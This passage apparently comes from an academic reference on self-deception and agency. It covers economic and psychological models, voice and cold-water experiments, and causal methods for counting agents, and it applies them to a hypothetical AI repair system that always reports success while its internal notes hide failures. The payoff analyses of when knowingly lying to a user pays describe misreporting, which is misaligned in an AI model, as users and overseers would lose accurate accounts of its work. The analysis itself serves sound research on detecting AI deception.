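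The two selves disagree because each gives extra weight to its own present. Suppose, using numbers chosen for this report, that the project takes 3 points of effort on Self 1's day and yields 10 points later if it succeeds, and that each self halves the value of whatever comes after its own day. For Self 0, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so the project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.3. Self 1 has to make the effort now and halves only the reward, so for Self 1 the chance must be above 0.6. Suppose also that the chance is 0.8 without bad news and 0.4 with it. After bad news, Self 0 still wants the work done but Self 1 would refuse, so Self 0 has a reason to hide the news.

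Self 1 knows that its memory is selective. Let $q$ be the probability that there was no bad news, and $\rho$ the probability that Self 1 remembers bad news if there was some. When Self 1 remembers nothing bad, the probability that there really was nothing is

$$r=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-\rho)}.$$

If $q$ is 0.6 and Self 0 hides all bad news, $r$ is also 0.6. Self 1 then puts the chance of success at 0.64 and does the work, even though it knows Self 0's policy. If $q$ is 0.4, the same policy leaves Self 1 with an estimate of 0.56, and Self 1 gives up even when there was no bad news. Bénabou and Tirole call this effect "the spoiling of good news by self-doubt". Self 0 then has to hide bad news less often. If the penalty for hiding it is small enough, Self 0 hides two-thirds of it in equilibrium. The believer also wrote false notes after two-thirds of failures when only four repairs in ten succeeded.

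When the effort required can vary, the same person may have more than one equilibrium. If Self 1 trusts its memory, hiding bad news can make it so confident that it takes on work even Self 0 thinks isn't worth the effort. Self 0 then does better to be honest, so Self 1 is right to trust its memory. If Self 1 is suspicious of its memory, hiding bad news raises its confidence only a little and is less likely to make it overconfident. Self 0 therefore keeps hiding bad news, and Self 1 is right to be suspicious.

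Ike needed a loss of memory and a change in preferences to deceive his later self, and this model has both. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that Audi prefers to call a closely related kind of scheme "self-caused deception".

Bénabou and Tirole take their evidence from other people's work. They quote Charles Darwin, who made a point of writing down facts that went against his theories because he had noticed that he forgot them more easily than favourable ones. They also cite studies in which people remembered their successes better than their failures. Both fit the two-part model, but they would also fit an undivided mind that dwells on pleasant things. A more distinctive prediction of the model is that when information about one's ability is easy to avoid, confident people will avoid it more than unconfident people because they have more to lose. According to the paper, psychologists haven't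 settled which group is more defensive, although somewhat more of the evidence points to the confident.

### Recognising one's own voice

The best-known attempt to detect people holding both beliefs at once came before either model. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, set four conditions for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They then played recordings of voices to 60 undergraduates and asked whose each voice was. People tend to dislike their own recorded voice, so they have some motive not to recognise it. When the students misidentified a voice, other measurements suggested that they had identified it correctly at some level. For example, when they failed to recognise their own voice, their skin's electrical conductance often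 changed in a way that suggested recognition.

In a second experiment, with another 60 undergraduates, the researchers first gave each student an experience of success or failure. The students who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often.

In the first experiment, as in the forty-test case, an internal quantity conflicts with a report. Both cases are weak evidence of self-deception because the internal quantity may not be a belief. Mele raised this objection to the experiment, arguing that a physiological response needn't amount to a belief. The response isn't a behavioural belief, since nobody chose an action based on it.

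Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, raised a more serious problem. They reported almost exactly the same results with a target voice that wasn't the listener's own. If the skin response and the answer conflict just as often for somebody else's voice, dislike of one's own voice can't explain the conflict. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim replied that their case also rested on the experiments that varied the motive, and Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations of those. One explanation (this reference's own) is that failure makes people slower to say "that's me" and success makes them quicker. That would produce both kinds of error in the second experiment without a hidden belief or a second party, though a motive may well be involved.

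In 1994, Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied a patient who provides better evidence that one person can register two contradictory things. After a stroke, he seemed unaware of anything on his left. When the researchers asked him whether a target was present, he was slow to say no if there was none. If there was a target on his left, he also said no, but much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on his right. He had evidently registered the target and stopped searching, yet he denied that it was there. But the case gives no sign that one part of him wanted to mislead the other, and a damaged connection between them would explain his answers.

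### Cheating on a medical test

Faking evidence goes further than misreporting what one has noticed. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, the experimenters told them that a person's tolerance of cold after exercise indicated which of two types of heart the person had, and that one type meant a shorter life. Half heard that the healthier type increases tolerance, and the other half heard that it reduces tolerance.

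Most students' tolerance changed in the direction that meant a healthy heart. According to the Stanford University News Service, most also denied consciously trying to change it. A significant minority admitted trying, and these students were pessimistic about their hearts.

The minority matter because they seem to have tried to deceive themselves and failed. In the self-signalling model, their interpreters had seen through the attempt. Mele's explanation needs only one party. On his account, the students' wish for healthy hearts led them to shift their tolerance and also to believe that they weren't doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this attributes too much to motivation. They argue that whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register the difference between the natural level and the faked one, so it must have known the truth.

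I don't think any part of a student who hopes to last longer needs to store the time at which she would otherwise have stopped. She may find the water more bearable and still pull her arm out when it hurts too much.

Two later papers develop explanations that involve one person. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, use the distinction between intervening and observing. A student who deliberately keeps her arm in the water has intervened, so the time she lasts is weak evidence about her heart, just as a forced retreat was no evidence of the signaller's strength. She deceives herself by treating the time as something she merely observed. Sloman and his co-authors proposed that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to leave them a choice of interpretation, and tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked a dot.

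*Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment in which women changed their tolerance of pain when it was supposed to predict the future quality of their skin. Their judgements of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that a person divides her belief about what caused her behaviour between her own choice and something outside her control, and adjusts the division as it suits her. This model has a single agent, whose motives influence her beliefs about causes she is uncertain of.

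Cheating at ordinary tests can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave some participants a test with hints to the answers printed underneath. Those participants then predicted higher scores than a control group did on a second test without hints, although the two groups' actual scores didn't differ. In a follow-up, *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, participants who received real negative feedback were still overconfident on the second test but no longer by the third. The overconfidence lasted longer when the feedback was ambiguous or absent. An interpreter that takes the first score at face value would produce this pattern, but so would a person who gave herself too much credit for a score that the hints had raised.

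### Guessing about Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed an experiment to test the self-signalling model. In the first phase, 85 Princeton students looked at 100 Korean characters, which they couldn't read, and judged whether each looked more "male" or more "female". The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned 2 cents. In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, which was pure luck. A correct guess also earned 2 cents. Then they saw the character and classified it again. Nobody told them how they were doing.

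A student who guesses "male" and then sees a female-looking character can admit that she guessed wrong or decide that the character looks male. Calling it male can't make the guess right, and it probably costs her the 2 cents for a correct classification. To vary the temptation to stick with the guess, the researchers offered one group a $40 bonus for the three best guessers and the other group $40 for the three best classifiers.

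Let $a$ be the value of a correct guess and $c$ the value of a correct classification. After guessing "male", a student whose deep belief gives the character a probability θ of being male should call it male if

$$c(2\theta-1)+\lambda a\,(E_m-E_f)>0,$$

where $E_m$ and $E_f$ are the probabilities that the interpreter gives to "male" after hearing each answer. Without the second term she would call it male only if θ was above one half. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely, $\lambda$ is 1, $a$ equals $c$ and the interpreter takes her answer at face value. Then $E_m$ is 0.75 and $E_f$ is 0.25, and she says "male" whenever θ is above 0.25. (This example is this reference's own.) A larger bonus for guessing lowers the threshold further, and a larger bonus for classifying raises it.

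The paper also derives $\lambda>2c/a$ as the condition under which a student with a fully aware interpreter would confirm every guess, whatever she saw. This seems to be a mistake, because the formula assumes that the interpreter is equally sure of the classification after either answer. Here a confirming answer would leave it only 50 per cent sure, while an admission would leave it certain. Without that assumption the condition becomes $\lambda>2c/(a-c)$, which can hold only if a correct guess is worth more than a correct classification. The correction doesn't affect the prediction about the bonuses.

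The results support that prediction:

| Share of all trials | $40 for classifying | $40 for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Student changed her classification to match her guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Student changed her classification to contradict her guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

The second row shows how often students changed their minds for no evident reason, so the difference measures the bias. It was more than twice as large when the money rewarded guessing. The bias was significant at the 5 per cent level for 53 per cent of individual students in the classifying group and 73 per cent in the guessing group.

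The self-deception was costly, as the paper says, but the cost was small. Among the 30 most biased students, accuracy fell from 66.2 per cent in the first phase to 62.8 per cent in the second. At 2 cents an answer, each student lost about 7 cents on average.

The effect of the bonus doesn't require two parties, since a motivated bias in a single agent would also vary with the stakes. The stronger evidence for the model is that the students seem to have behaved in two ways. The 20 with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess, as though they believed themselves. The 30 with a strong bias confirmed their guesses quickly and gained no confidence from it, which looks like the student's ritual announcement. Motivated bias doesn't explain this second group well, because a bias that leaves belief unchanged is hardly a bias. Funkhouser had made the same point about failed self-deception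 in general.

However, the researchers inferred awareness from how often a student confirmed her guesses, rather than measuring it. They reasoned that anyone who is "right" three times out of four ought to get suspicious. Average confidence didn't differ significantly between students with no bias, a moderate bias and a strong one (3.08, 3.32 and 2.92 on a five-point scale). Across all the students, the rise in confidence after a confirmed guess was significant only on a one-tailed test. The evidence that this rise peaks at a moderate rate of confirmation, about 65 per cent, is statistically much firmer.

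A more mundane explanation could also account for the strongly biased students. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules and thought that a matching classification would help their guess count as correct. They would then confirm their guesses more often when guessing paid more, do it quickly, feel no surer about the character, and lose a few cents. The paper points out that these students weren't careless, since they were the most accurate group in the first phase, but careful people misunderstand instructions too. A short quiz on the scoring rules before the second phase would have helped rule this out.

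### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Von Hippel and Trivers hypothesize that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, but none of these experiments had an audience to fool. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while pretending otherwise, and the strain or the wrong emotion may give her away. If she believes what she says, she has nothing to hide. Bénabou and Tirole list being more convincing to others as one of three reasons for wanting a flattering view of oneself, along with the pleasure of having one and its effect on motivation.

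In the earlier game with an audience, the believer kept the speaker misinformed so that the user would trust its report. How much that is worth depends on how often people catch a knowing liar. Keep the same payoffs, 2 points for an accepted report of success and minus 1 for a lie that the user catches, but let the user catch a knowing lie only with probability $k$. (This extension is again this reference's own.) After a failure, a speaker that knows the truth and lies expects

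$$2(1-k)-k=2-3k,$$

while a speaker that doesn't know gets 2. If the user catches one lie in ten, ignorance is worth 0.3 points, and if acting on the false belief would cost the system more than that, it does better to lie knowingly. The hypothesis therefore needs knowing lies to be fairly easy to spot, or false beliefs to be cheap.

*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* tests one step in the argument. The researchers induced self-deception in one group and deception in another under the same conditions, then asked participants how much mental effort they had used. The self-deceivers reported a lower load, as predicted. But this result relies on self-report, and a lower load helps people deceive others only if an audience can detect the difference. The result also doesn't show that people deceive themselves *in order to* save effort, since a person with an ordinary motivated bias would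 find it just as easy to say what she believes.

Other evidence suggests that self-deception may not hide every sign of deception. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* reports such signs in the behaviour and the skin's electrical activity of people who had received only uncertain feedback about their performance. The paper speculates that these people were partly deceiving themselves before they deceived someone else, though it also suggests that they were telling a "partial lie", neither fully honest nor fully deceptive. If the first suggestion is right, self-deception left some of the signs that it is supposed to remove.

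## Does the verdict describe the system or only the way it was modelled?

Adding the two parts' scores together turns the note-and-report game into a game for one agent. The system still reports success every time, but the deception inside it disappears. (The models and arithmetic in what follows are this reference's own, unless a source is named.) The single agent sees the result of the repair, writes the note, writes the report, and gets

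$$U=2\,[\text{report is success}]+[\text{note matches result}]+[\text{report matches result}].$$

After a failed repair it has four options:

| Note | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "failure" | success | 3 |
| "failure" | failure | 2 |
| "success" | success | 2 |
| "success" | failure | 1 |

After a successful repair, the agent earns the most, 4, by writing "success" in its notes and reporting success. It therefore always reports success, like the speaker in the two-agent model, but its notes are always accurate.

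If the system is modelled as a single agent, it can't deceive itself under the formal definition, and it has no false belief either. When it writes the note after a failure, it believes the repair failed, because it would have written "success" if the repair had worked. When it writes the report, it has no behavioural belief either way, because it would report success regardless. This model makes the system look like an ordinary liar. Someone who had only the reports could use either model, and so reach either verdict.

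### Experiments that separate the two models

The two models agree about the reports but disagree about much else. After a failed repair, they predict the following:

| | Believer and speaker | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Note | "success" | "failure" |
| Report if an outsider makes the note read "failure" | failure | success |
| Report if the speaker also sees the result | failure | success |
| Report if an accurate note earns 3 points | failure | success |
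| Report if an accurate report earns 3 points | success | failure |

In the row where an accurate note earns 3 points, the believer does better by writing "failure" than by getting the speaker to make a false report, so the speaker learns the truth and reports it. The single agent was already writing accurate notes, so its behaviour doesn't change. In the row where an accurate report earns 3 points, the single agent admits the failure, which now earns it 4 points instead of 3. The speaker would also gain from an accurate report, but it can't tell which repairs failed.

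An experimenter who can't find the note could lower the success rate instead, perhaps by giving the system harder programs to repair. If only four repairs in ten succeed, the single agent still reports success every time. The speaker becomes suspicious of the notes, and in equilibrium the system reports success in only 40% of runs. (This wouldn't work with a credulous speaker, which would go on repeating every note.)

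Adding the scores is only one way to build a one-agent model, but almost no other score would make a single agent behave exactly like the pair. When the speaker can see only the note, the believer writes "success" and the speaker reports success in every run. Once the speaker can see the result, it reports accurately, and the believer, which can no longer influence it, writes accurate notes. A single agent could follow either pattern in both situations, because even if it saw only the note when writing the report, it could write accurate notes and repeat them. To imitate the pair, it would have to choose the first pattern in the first situation and the second pattern in the other. Each choice requires the chosen pattern to score at least as high as the alternative, so an agent with a fixed score for each combination of result, note and report can imitate the pair only if the two patterns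 score exactly the same.

It is easy to do the reverse and imitate the single agent with a pair. We give the believer the point for accurate notes and the speaker everything else. The believer then writes accurate notes, and the speaker reads them and reports success anyway. This pair matches the single agent in every row of the table. It also contains no internal deception, because the notes are true. We can therefore use the experiments to tell whether one part is deceiving another, but not how many agents there are.

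That makes the verdict testable if someone can carry out the experiments. If nobody can read or alter the note, change the rewards, vary the success rate or show the speaker the result, the choice of model is a convention. The choice is also a convention in the earlier game with an audience, where the believer hides the log so that the speaker will sound sincere. The believer deceives the speaker in the two-agent model, but the formal definition rules out deception in the model with one forgetful agent. No intervention on the game could distinguish the two models, because they have the same graph, scores and best policies.

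### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* sets out a general method for drawing game graphs from experiments like these. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left.

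The "chance to learn" makes this a mechanism intervention. The experimenter puts the mouse through many rounds and makes the change in all of them, whereas an ordinary intervention would move the cheese in only one round.

The method then has three steps.

1. *Find out which rules respond to which.* The experimenter holds every mechanism fixed except two, varies one of these, and sees whether the other changes. The mouse's rule responds both to the iciness of the floor and to where the cheese tends to be.
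2. *Find out which responses are for something the agent wants for its own sake.* The paper calls the arrows for these responses *terminal*. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule is terminal if it passes two tests: the rule still responds when the variable no longer affects anything else, and the rule stops responding when the decision no longer affects anything. The arrow from the cheese passes both. The arrow from the ice fails, because once the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice.
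3. *Group the variables.* A variable whose rule has a terminal arrow coming in is a decision, and one with a terminal arrow going out is a utility. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent.

*Discovering Agents* proves that this recovers the true game graph under five assumptions. Among other things, the agents must respond optimally to any set of mechanism interventions and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to install any deterministic rule for any variable. These are strong assumptions for a neural network, which may adapt slowly or badly.

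To apply the method to the note-and-report game, we can keep the notes accurate and cut the reward for a report of success from 2 points to half a point. After a failure, the single agent used to get 3 points for reporting success and 2 for admitting the failure. It now gets 1.5 for reporting success and still gets 2 for admitting the failure, so it admits the failure. The speaker never received that reward, so it goes on repeating the accurate notes. The reward for good news therefore has a terminal arrow to the report in the one-agent model but not in the two-agent model, where it reaches only the note. Grouping by connection correctly gives one agent in the first model and two in the second.

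### Parts that share a goal

The grouping step also counts parts that serve a single utility as one agent. This rule sometimes gives the wrong result, so we can't simply use it to answer our question. *Discovering Agents* applies the method to an "assistance game", in which a human acts on her preferences and a robot tries to help, learning about those preferences only from what she does. Both have the same utility, so the method labels them one agent. The paper calls this incorrect and explains that the game breaks one of the method's assumptions, because the arrows don't distinguish between agents that want the same thing.

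Two agents with the same score don't always behave like one agent either, because they can fail to coordinate. For example, the believer and the speaker could both have the combined score $U$ from above but choose their policies separately. If the speaker repeats the notes, the believer gets 2 points after a failure whichever note it writes, so it loses nothing by always writing "success". Neither agent can then gain by changing only its own policy, and they average 3.8 points. A single agent choosing both policies gets 3.9. This bad equilibrium depends on the tie between the believer's options after a failure.

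The paper suggests that a condition involving *sufficient recall* might distinguish agents that share a utility. Roughly, a group of decisions has sufficient recall if one can work out the best rule for each in turn, without circular dependence. In the shared-score game, a speaker that sees only the note has to know the note-writing rule before it can choose a reporting rule, and the believer has to know the reporting rule before it can choose a note-writing rule. This dependence is circular, so the pair would count as two agents. If the speaker can also see the result, it doesn't need to know the note-writing rule, and the pair could count as one.

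This proposal would count two agents in the audience game, and so would classify it as deception, but only by adding a rule for counting agents, without any new experiment. The rule would also count a forgetful person as two agents, which is a serious drawback if the aim was to find a case of *self*-deception.

### Training on one objective

When a network is trained on one objective, the method finds at most one agent if we include the training process, because every part of the network serves the same utility. If we analyse only the finished network, the method usually finds none. According to *Discovering Agents*, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) is not in general an agent once training stops, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if those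 effects had been different.

The paper treats a thermostat in the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. A component that leaves test failures out of its summaries might also be an agent only in this sense. It wouldn't adapt to a speaker that had learned to distrust it, though further training might make it adapt.

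Neither way of drawing the boundary gives a believer and a speaker. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion that two parts are one self if they acquired their aims in a single training process. A shared origin helps to make the parts one self, but if they also share an objective, they are one agent, which can't deceive itself. They can be one self and still be a separate believer and speaker only if a single training process gives them different objectives.

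A trained network might also count as an agent if it changes its behaviour when its input describes a change in the world. *Discovering Agents* classifies humans as agents largely because they adapt when someone tells them what has changed. Such a network could pass the test without retraining, and different parts of it might respond to different things.

### The actor and the critic

Some AI systems do train their parts on different objectives. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses an action. The action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is that prediction and $R$ is the actual reward, so the critic does best by predicting accurately.

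*Discovering Agents* finds two agents here, the actor and the critic. If we change how actions affect the world, the critic adapts, because its predictions would otherwise be wrong. The actor doesn't adapt if the critic's predictions are held fixed, because its score stays the same. But it changes its behaviour once the critic's predictions change, so the system as a whole still pursues reward.

The paper then gives a coarser graph, which leaves out the critic and its predictions. In this graph, one agent chooses an action that affects the state and then the reward, and its objective is the reward. The paper calls this an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. It rejects another one-agent graph, which keeps all the variables but treats only the critic as an agent, because an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state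 or the reward.

The critic can't deceive the actor about reward, even if we treat the critic as a believer because it evaluates and the actor as a speaker because it acts. Suppose a careful repair would earn 0.9 and a quick patch 0.3, but the critic predicts 0.1 for the repair and 0.3 for the patch. The actor chooses the patch. It would still choose the patch if it observed that the repair would earn 0.9, because its choice depends on the critic's predictions and not on the reward. Under the behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about which action earns more, so nobody can deceive it about that. It does have a belief about which action the critic rates more highly, and that belief is true.

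An actor with some stake in the real reward could be deceived. If it also got $w$ points for every point of reward, the patch would be worth $0.3+0.3w$ and the careful repair $0.1+0.9w$. When $w$ is above one third, learning the truth would make the actor switch to the careful repair, so it could have a false belief about the reward. Whether an actor-critic system can contain internal deception therefore depends on what the actor cares about, and can't be determined by counting the agents.

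### When several agents make one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that *Discovering Agents* gives no argument for why the coarser graph is acceptable. They supply one using *causal abstraction*, the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, and which detailed interventions correspond to which simple ones. The simple model is a valid summary if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same prediction as making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

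They prove that the one-agent graph is a valid summary of the actor-critic system, and that its agent chooses the best response when its utility is the reward. In their model the critic has to predict the reward for the different actions the actor might take, which seems essential. If the critic is scored only on the action that the actor actually takes, the example with the quick patch is a Nash equilibrium. The critic's prediction for the patch is exactly right, so it has nothing to gain by changing its predictions, and the actor prefers the patch to an action with a predicted reward of 0.1. But a single agent maximising reward would choose the careful repair, so the one-agent graph gives the wrong answer. (In practice, designers usually make the actor try other actions now and then, which would expose the critic's mistake.)

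A single-agent model also fails to fit the deceptive equilibrium in the note-and-report game. The believer and speaker earn 3.8 points between them, while one agent maximising their combined score would earn 3.9. When one part misleads another, the system often does worse than a single agent would, so a one-agent model mispredicts it. The audience game is an exception, because hiding the log is the best thing the whole system can do.

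Jørgensen and colleagues also use the framework to ask *how well* a group resembles an agent. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, the citizens vote on how much their country pollutes. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the predictions with a baseline that assumed no change:

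| How the country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

(Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting charges people for the losses their votes impose on others.) How closely a country resembles a single agent thus depends heavily on how it combines its citizens' wishes. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept. They also note that a group may count as an agent under one notion of rationality but not another, so a modeller has to choose the notion too.

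Changing how a system is described can't turn every system into an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the detailed parts behind a supposed agent all follow rules that stay fixed whatever happens to the rest of the system, no faithful summary makes those parts a non-trivial agent. The result assumes that every intervention in the summary has a detailed counterpart, and that the summary doesn't merge different values of the variables the supposed agent depends on. It is limited to non-trivial agents because anything counts as an agent if its score is constant. Every action is then optimal, so calling it an agent predicts nothing about what it will do. A frozen believer and a frozen speaker therefore don't become an agent simply because someone models them as one unit, which agrees with what *Discovering Agents* concludes about frozen policies.

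### How much does it help to assume a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, argue that the agent-finding method depends too heavily on how one draws the model. Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and runs towards it. The method finds an agent if the modeller draws the cheese's position as a mechanism variable, but not if the modeller draws it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. MacDermott and colleagues say that these are essentially the same causal model, and complain that the method does not define what makes a variable a mechanism.

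*Discovering Agents* partly answers this criticism by distinguishing mechanism interventions, which last over many rounds, from ordinary ones, which affect a single round. The distinction is real, and researchers can apply it in experiments. But requiring a lasting change seems arbitrary for systems that adapt within a single round. The criticism therefore seems right about the mouse that can see the cheese, but less damaging for a system that adapts only through retraining.

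Their alternative follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They measure how much it helps. Take a goal, expressed as a utility $U$, and consider policies that pursue it with varying competence but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action $d$ after observation $o$ with probability

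$$\pi_\beta(d\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,o]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',o]}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means greater competence. Choose the $\beta$ that best predicts what the system does. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the system's actions, minus the average for guessing at random.

For a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, and gets 1 point for finding it and −1 otherwise, the best $\beta$ is $\log 2$. The prediction then scores −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese gets 0.69, the most possible with two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the measure only reflects how well the goal predicts behaviour. The measure is zero if the system can't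 affect the goal at all.

We can use the measure to ask whether the reports aim at good news or at accuracy. Nine repairs in ten succeed, and every report is of success unless the table says otherwise:

| What the reporting part sees and does | Fit with wanting good news | Fit with wanting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sees notes that all read "success" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sees the result, still always reports success | 0.69 | 0.37 |
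| Sees the result, reports failures accurately | 0.37 | 0.69 |

If the reporting part sees only the notes, both goals predict its behaviour perfectly, since reporting success every time is also its best attempt at accuracy. If it also sees the result, the two goals predict different behaviour. The new measure therefore avoids the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables but still needs the experiment. MacDermott and colleagues say the measure's main drawback is that a goal which predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may not do so elsewhere, and they suggest that measuring under interventions may help.

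The scores for good news are also somewhat suspect. MacDermott and colleagues warn that deterministic policies all get the highest possible score with respect to their own actions, since a system that always does the same thing fits the goal of doing that thing. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. A better test would use a downstream effect as the goal, such as whether the user accepts the repair.

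One of their experiments shows how the best-fitting goal can differ from the official one. An agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead measured goal-directedness towards whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest squares, as though it wanted only those. Similarly, a believer trained to write useful notes might behave in a way that better fits the goal of writing cheerful ones.

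### Is there a fact about how many agents there are?

On a realist reading, experiments can find out whether a system contains a believer and a speaker. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, says that an agent must be causally distinguishable from its environment and from other agents, and that researchers generally treat identifying an agent as a prerequisite for crediting it with reasoning or planning. People often skip the step of identifying the agents. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car with a human driver, a driving assistant and an obstacle detector, and treat all three as agents. Their method for turning causal models into games takes the set of agents as given. But the detector just signals whenever there is an obstacle. It could send the assistant a false signal if it broke, but the model gives it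 no reason to send one.

The best argument for realism is that how a system would respond doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Describing the speaker differently doesn't change whether it would report the failure if it saw the result. The rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, however useful it might be to say that the rock wants to block the pipe. The note-and-report experiments also rule out whole families of one-agent models, which they couldn't do if the choice of model were only a matter of taste.

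On the pragmatic reading, calling something an agent is a way of predicting it, so we should use as many agents as make the predictions good and manageable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a strong version of this. It lists four requirements for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that applying any of these requires a choice of frame that the system itself doesn't determine. For example, the boundary of a learning program could be drawn around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers, and this can change which policy counts as optimal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having that temperature as its goal. The paper describes its case as purely philosophical and leaves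 a formal definition of these frames, and a proof, to later work.

The actor-critic system gives pragmatists a strong argument, because the two-agent and one-agent graphs can both be accurate. *Discovering Agents* goes further and accepts that which variables count as decisions or utilities depends on which variables the modeller includes. In its example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that the thermometer will give correct readings. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. It is also reasonable to leave out the blueprint, which makes the thermometer the decision, or to leave out correctness, which makes the thermometer the utility.

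I think the realists are right about the system's responses, but the pragmatists are right about the number of agents, since nobody has to choose between one agent and two if both descriptions predict every response correctly. The important question for self-deception is whether the two descriptions agree about deception. In the note-and-report game, a pair with an accurate believer and a lying speaker behaves like a single liar, and neither description contains an internal deception. In the audience game the descriptions disagree, and I doubt there is a further fact to discover in that case.

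A verdict that depends on where the boundary is drawn may still be a matter of fact. A department can be in debt while the company that owns it is in profit, and both are facts about the company's finances. Similarly, "the speaker is deceived" and "the system is not deceived" may both be true, because the first is about a part of the system and the second is about the whole.

A modeller also can't invent whatever variables would produce the desired verdict. *Discovering Agents* advises that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and that no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. For an internal "note" in the forty-test system to meet this standard, researchers would need to say which quantity is the note, read it after failed repairs, and change it without also changing the report directly. If the note is just the first half of the computation that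 produces the report, changing it may damage the speaker instead of giving it different information, and a changed report would then not be evidence of deception.

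## What could count as the believer and the speaker in a language model?

A language model has no component labelled "believer" or "speaker". It turns the text so far into a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), a sampling rule picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. But researchers have compared several pairs of things in language models that resemble a belief and a statement. For any such pair to be a case of internal deception, one side must be able to influence the other, and the two must have different information and different aims. (The tests and worked numbers proposed below are this reference's own, unless a source is named.)

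### A truth signal inside the network

One candidate for the believer is a pattern in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers feed a model true and false statements and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations which statements are true. If the probe classifies a statement as false and the model asserts it anyway, the activations look like the believer and the output looks like the speaker.

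A probe can succeed without finding a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief. It should track the truth (*accuracy*), fit together across related claims, for example by not rating both a claim and its negation as likely (*coherence*), work the same way across subjects (*uniformity*), and influence what the model does (*use*). They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, partly because many structures in a model will probably be roughly coherent by the tests used in current probing. The quantity in the forty-test system tracks test failures accurately, but it would be a poor candidate for a belief if it had no effect on what the system did.

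In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. In large models, the activations distinguished true from false statements well. The models' behaviour changed reliably when the researchers pushed the activations along the direction a probe had found, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

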